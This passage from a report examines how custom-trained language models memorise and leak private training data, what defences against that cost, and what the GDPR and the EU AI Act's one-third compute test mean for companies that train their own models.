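Li and colleagues also tested models other teams had built by continued pre-training. Meditron, a medical model based on Llama 2, reproduced 30-token passages from clinical guidelines in 10.5% of responses, compared with 1.2% for Llama 2. The version of Meditron with ten times as many weights reached 21.8%. Much of this was harmless. Of 400 longer passages the researchers read, 192 were the same disclaimer.

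Later training removes little of what a model has memorised. After fine-tuning on medical questions, Meditron's memorisation rate for 50-token passages fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports a similarly small drop, from 13.6% to 11.4%, after developers trained an open model further on a new mixture of text. A third of that mixture came from the original corpus, which probably helped preserve the memorised passages.

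Those two figures come from tests that prompted the models with the openings of documents from the corpus. With generic prompts, the same models produced almost no full matches of 50 tokens or more. An employee who asks a routine question is therefore unlikely to receive someone's file by accident. An insider who already has part of a file and wants the rest is a greater danger.

A controlled experiment confirms that training causes the copying. In *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers trained models on invented documents that no model could have seen. At first the models could complete almost none of them, but after repeated passes they reproduced the documents' endings word for word. They still couldn't complete invented documents left out of the training.

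### Why document permissions don't carry over

Software can apply a user's access rights to each file in a document store, but it can't apply those rights to a model's weights, because the model uses the same weights to answer every user. If a bank trains one model on personnel files, loan files and merger plans, a branch employee's questions go to a model shaped by all three.

EU market abuse rules require a company to keep a list of everyone with access to inside information. If a bank trained a model on merger plans and 5,000 employees used it, the bank would struggle to say who belonged on that list.

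The bank could train the model to refuse certain questions, but refusals are unreliable, as Phoenix's tests showed. The text also stays in the weights, and someone with a copy of the checkpoint can train the refusals away.

A safer approach is to train the shared model only on documents that all its users may read, and to keep the rest in a document store with access controls. If a department needs a model trained on restricted files, the bank can use LoRA to create a separate set of weights and load it only for that department. Ten departments would need ten sets, each with its own tests, and the bank would have to retrain them all whenever it changed the base model.

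### Defences and their costs

Removing duplicates is probably the easiest defence against memorisation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that the passages memorised by a model with 1.4 billion weights shared far more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other passages did. It also cites earlier work in which repetition alone couldn't explain which secrets a model memorised, so a passage that appears only once can still be at risk.

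Deduplication also conflicts with repeating important material to emphasise it. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* describes repeating Singapore's legislation, which makes sense because laws are public, but a bank should avoid repeating client files.

Removing personal data before training protects people more directly, but software misses some of it. In 200 of the hospital model's outputs, Li and colleagues found 30 identifying details that their detection tool had missed. They also found 98 sensitive items outside the standard definition, such as a history of substance use or a family death. Removing all these details by hand would be slow, and a model for detecting fraud may need some of them.

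Stopping the training earlier also reduces memorisation, but can make the model less accurate. In the hospital study, memorisation had already risen substantially after three or four passes through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Three more passes raised the memorisation rate from 7.5% to 11.6% and made the diagnoses worse. To bring the rate much below 7.5%, the hospital would have to stop before the seventh pass and accept a less accurate model.

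Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. During training, the software limits how far any one example can move the weights, then adds random noise to hide the influence that remains. The guarantee compares two training runs whose data differ by a single record. For any set S of possible finished models:

P(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without it) + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the protection. Leaving δ aside, if ε is 1, adding the record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, which is a weak guarantee, although actual leakage may be much lower.

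The guarantee covers one record, and a bank client may appear in many. With ten records and an ε of 1 for each, the limit for that client is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. To protect clients properly, the bank would have to group each client's records and add more noise. Noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare facts, which are often the reason for training a custom model. The method also slows training, because the software has to limit each example's effect separately. It does little to protect a hedge fund whose secret programming language appears in thousands of files.

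The customer can restrict who uses the model, log their questions and block answers that contain long passages from the corpus. But a filter for exact wording misses paraphrases, and the logs create another collection of sensitive data. Restricting the model to people cleared to read all its training data may be the most reliable protection, but if only 50 people have that clearance, the cost of training is much harder to justify.

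### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies to an organisation in the EU wherever it trains its models. Training on-premises can remove the need for a data processing contract with Mistral, provided Mistral's staff don't handle personal data. The customer still has the same duties towards the people whose data it uses.

The customer needs a legal basis for using their data. Companies often rely on legitimate interest, which involves a test with three steps. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board of EU data protection authorities, explains how the test applies to AI models:

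1. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest.
2. It must need the data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own.

The law firm's summary, CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, stresses that legitimate interest can't be the default basis for training.

The second step could be awkward for Forge customers, because a regulator could ask why the bank trained on full client files if retrieval or a corpus without names would work about as well. A bank that had tested retrieval first could answer with the results. The third step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who wrote to complain about a card fee in 2021 probably didn't expect the bank to train a model on the letter.

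Public authorities can't use legitimate interest for their official tasks, so a ministry normally needs a basis in the law that defines those tasks. Health data and other special categories require an additional justification.

#### When is a model anonymous?

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its weights, though it still applies to any personal data that users type in. The EDPB says that models trained on personal data aren't always anonymous and wants regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through questions, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

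The hospital model would almost certainly fail. A model trained on engineering manuals with the authors' names removed might pass, but the customer would need evidence that it does. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* recommends a standing procedure for assessing anonymity and documenting the risk of extraction.

If a model fails the test because its weights contain personal data, copying the weights to a cloud provider discloses that data, and sending them outside the EU is an international transfer. A bank that trains a model on-premises to avoid these legal questions could therefore still face them if it serves the model from a cloud.

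If a company trained a model unlawfully and the weights still contain personal data, regulators decide case by case whether it may keep using the model. If another company deploys the model, they consider whether that company appropriately checked how the developer obtained the data. A Forge customer may need to make that check on Mistral's base model, and a subsidiary on its parent bank's custom model. The EDPB thinks the unlawful training shouldn't affect the model's later use if the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it.

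#### Erasure requests

A person can ask an organisation to erase their data, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. Deleting a record from the training data doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record, starting from a checkpoint saved before the original training.

For a model with 24 billion weights trained on 10 billion tokens, the main run would take about 1,000 hours of H100 time, or $3,000 at $3 an hour. Repeating the first two stages of Phoenix would cost about $770,000. Both figures leave out post-training and new tests. A bank could instead block the person's details in the model's answers and remove the record at the next scheduled retraining, though a regulator might not accept the delay.

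The right to erasure has exceptions. Anti-money-laundering law, for example, requires banks to keep some client records for years. This requirement can justify keeping the records, but it doesn't oblige banks to train a model on them. Leaving people's files out of the corpus avoids the problem, and a document store can still supply them when an authorised employee needs them.

### Who counts as the provider under the EU AI Act?

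The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Mistral is the provider of its base models, but a customer that changes one enough can become the provider of the modified model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold. The customer becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. If the customer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines offer two fallbacks:

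- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (a third of 10²⁵) if the original is a model "with systemic risk", the act's category for the most capable models;
- about 3.3 × 10²² operations (a third of 10²³) for any other general-purpose model.

The act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate other models as posing it. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

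Where a model is trained can affect who counts as the modifier, because control over the weights is an important factor under the guidelines. A customer that trains on-premises has that control, but Mistral might have it when training runs on its own clusters. A customer still can't avoid the duties just by hiring Mistral, because an organisation that has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market is the provider.

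Keeping the model in-house may not avoid these duties either. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights. A bank's complaints model could meet either description. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that the act exempts internal models. A ministry could point out that the act's definition refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but the example about people's rights seems to cover much police work.

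The duties cover only the modification. The new provider must document it, inform anyone who builds the model into another product, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the added training data. A company that trained in-house for secrecy might not want to publish that summary. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

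### Two training runs under the one-third test

HTX uses Phoenix in Singapore, so suppose a European interior ministry carried out a run of the same size, 9.2 × 10²³ operations, on the same base model. It would become a provider if Mistral had trained the base model with less than three times as much computing:

3 × 9.2 × 10²³ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The ministry might not know Mistral's figure, because the act requires Mistral to document it for regulators but not to share it with customers. The ministry can still make a rough comparison using token counts, since both trained the same number of weights. The ministry would add 1.25 trillion tokens, so it would become a provider only if Mistral had used fewer than about 3.75 trillion.

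Mistral probably used more. The Commission's guidelines give token counts for six much smaller language models, and five of those used at least 10 trillion. On that evidence, the ministry probably wouldn't become a provider. But under the guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30%, and a guess based on other companies' models can't ensure that.

If the ministry couldn't get a better figure, the result would depend on the base model's classification. If the model were classified as having systemic risk, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the run would use only 28% of that. Otherwise, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²², and the run would use nearly 28 times that amount. Oddly, the ministry would then face more duties for modifying the less capable kind of model. A model of this size reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 13.6 trillion tokens, so either classification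 is plausible. The ministry should ask Mistral for both the figure and the classification before it starts.

The smaller run is much easier to assess. Training 24 billion weights on 10 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 4% of the lower fallback threshold, which the customer would reach at about 230 billion tokens. If the customer knew how much compute went into training the base model, it would become a provider only if Mistral had trained that model on fewer than 30 billion tokens, which is implausibly few for a modern model.

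| What the customer knows about the base model | Threshold | Run of Phoenix's size | 24-billion-weight run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its training compute | A third of that figure | Provider if the base took less than 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Provider if the base took less than 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| Only that it has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Only that it has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | Provider | Not a provider |

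A customer near a threshold has to count its computing carefully. The total includes computing that went into merged checkpoints, but not failed experiments or the training of a reward model. For a model with systemic risk, it also includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even for examples the customer discarded.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests that the original provider normally remains responsible for modifications below the threshold, but that selling the model under the customer's own name or trademark could shift responsibility to the customer. The Commission's FAQ mentions only the one-third test. A bank that wants to license its customized model to smaller banks should get legal advice on who would be responsible.

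### The dates that now apply

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

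The thresholds could still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of them among the Commission's priorities, so a customer planning a large training run should check them again before starting.

A customer that isn't a model provider may still have duties because of how it uses the model. The act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many used in employment and law enforcement. According to Mondaq, a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A bank that trains even a small model to help decide on loans therefore has about a year to prepare, whether it trains on Mistral's machines or its own.
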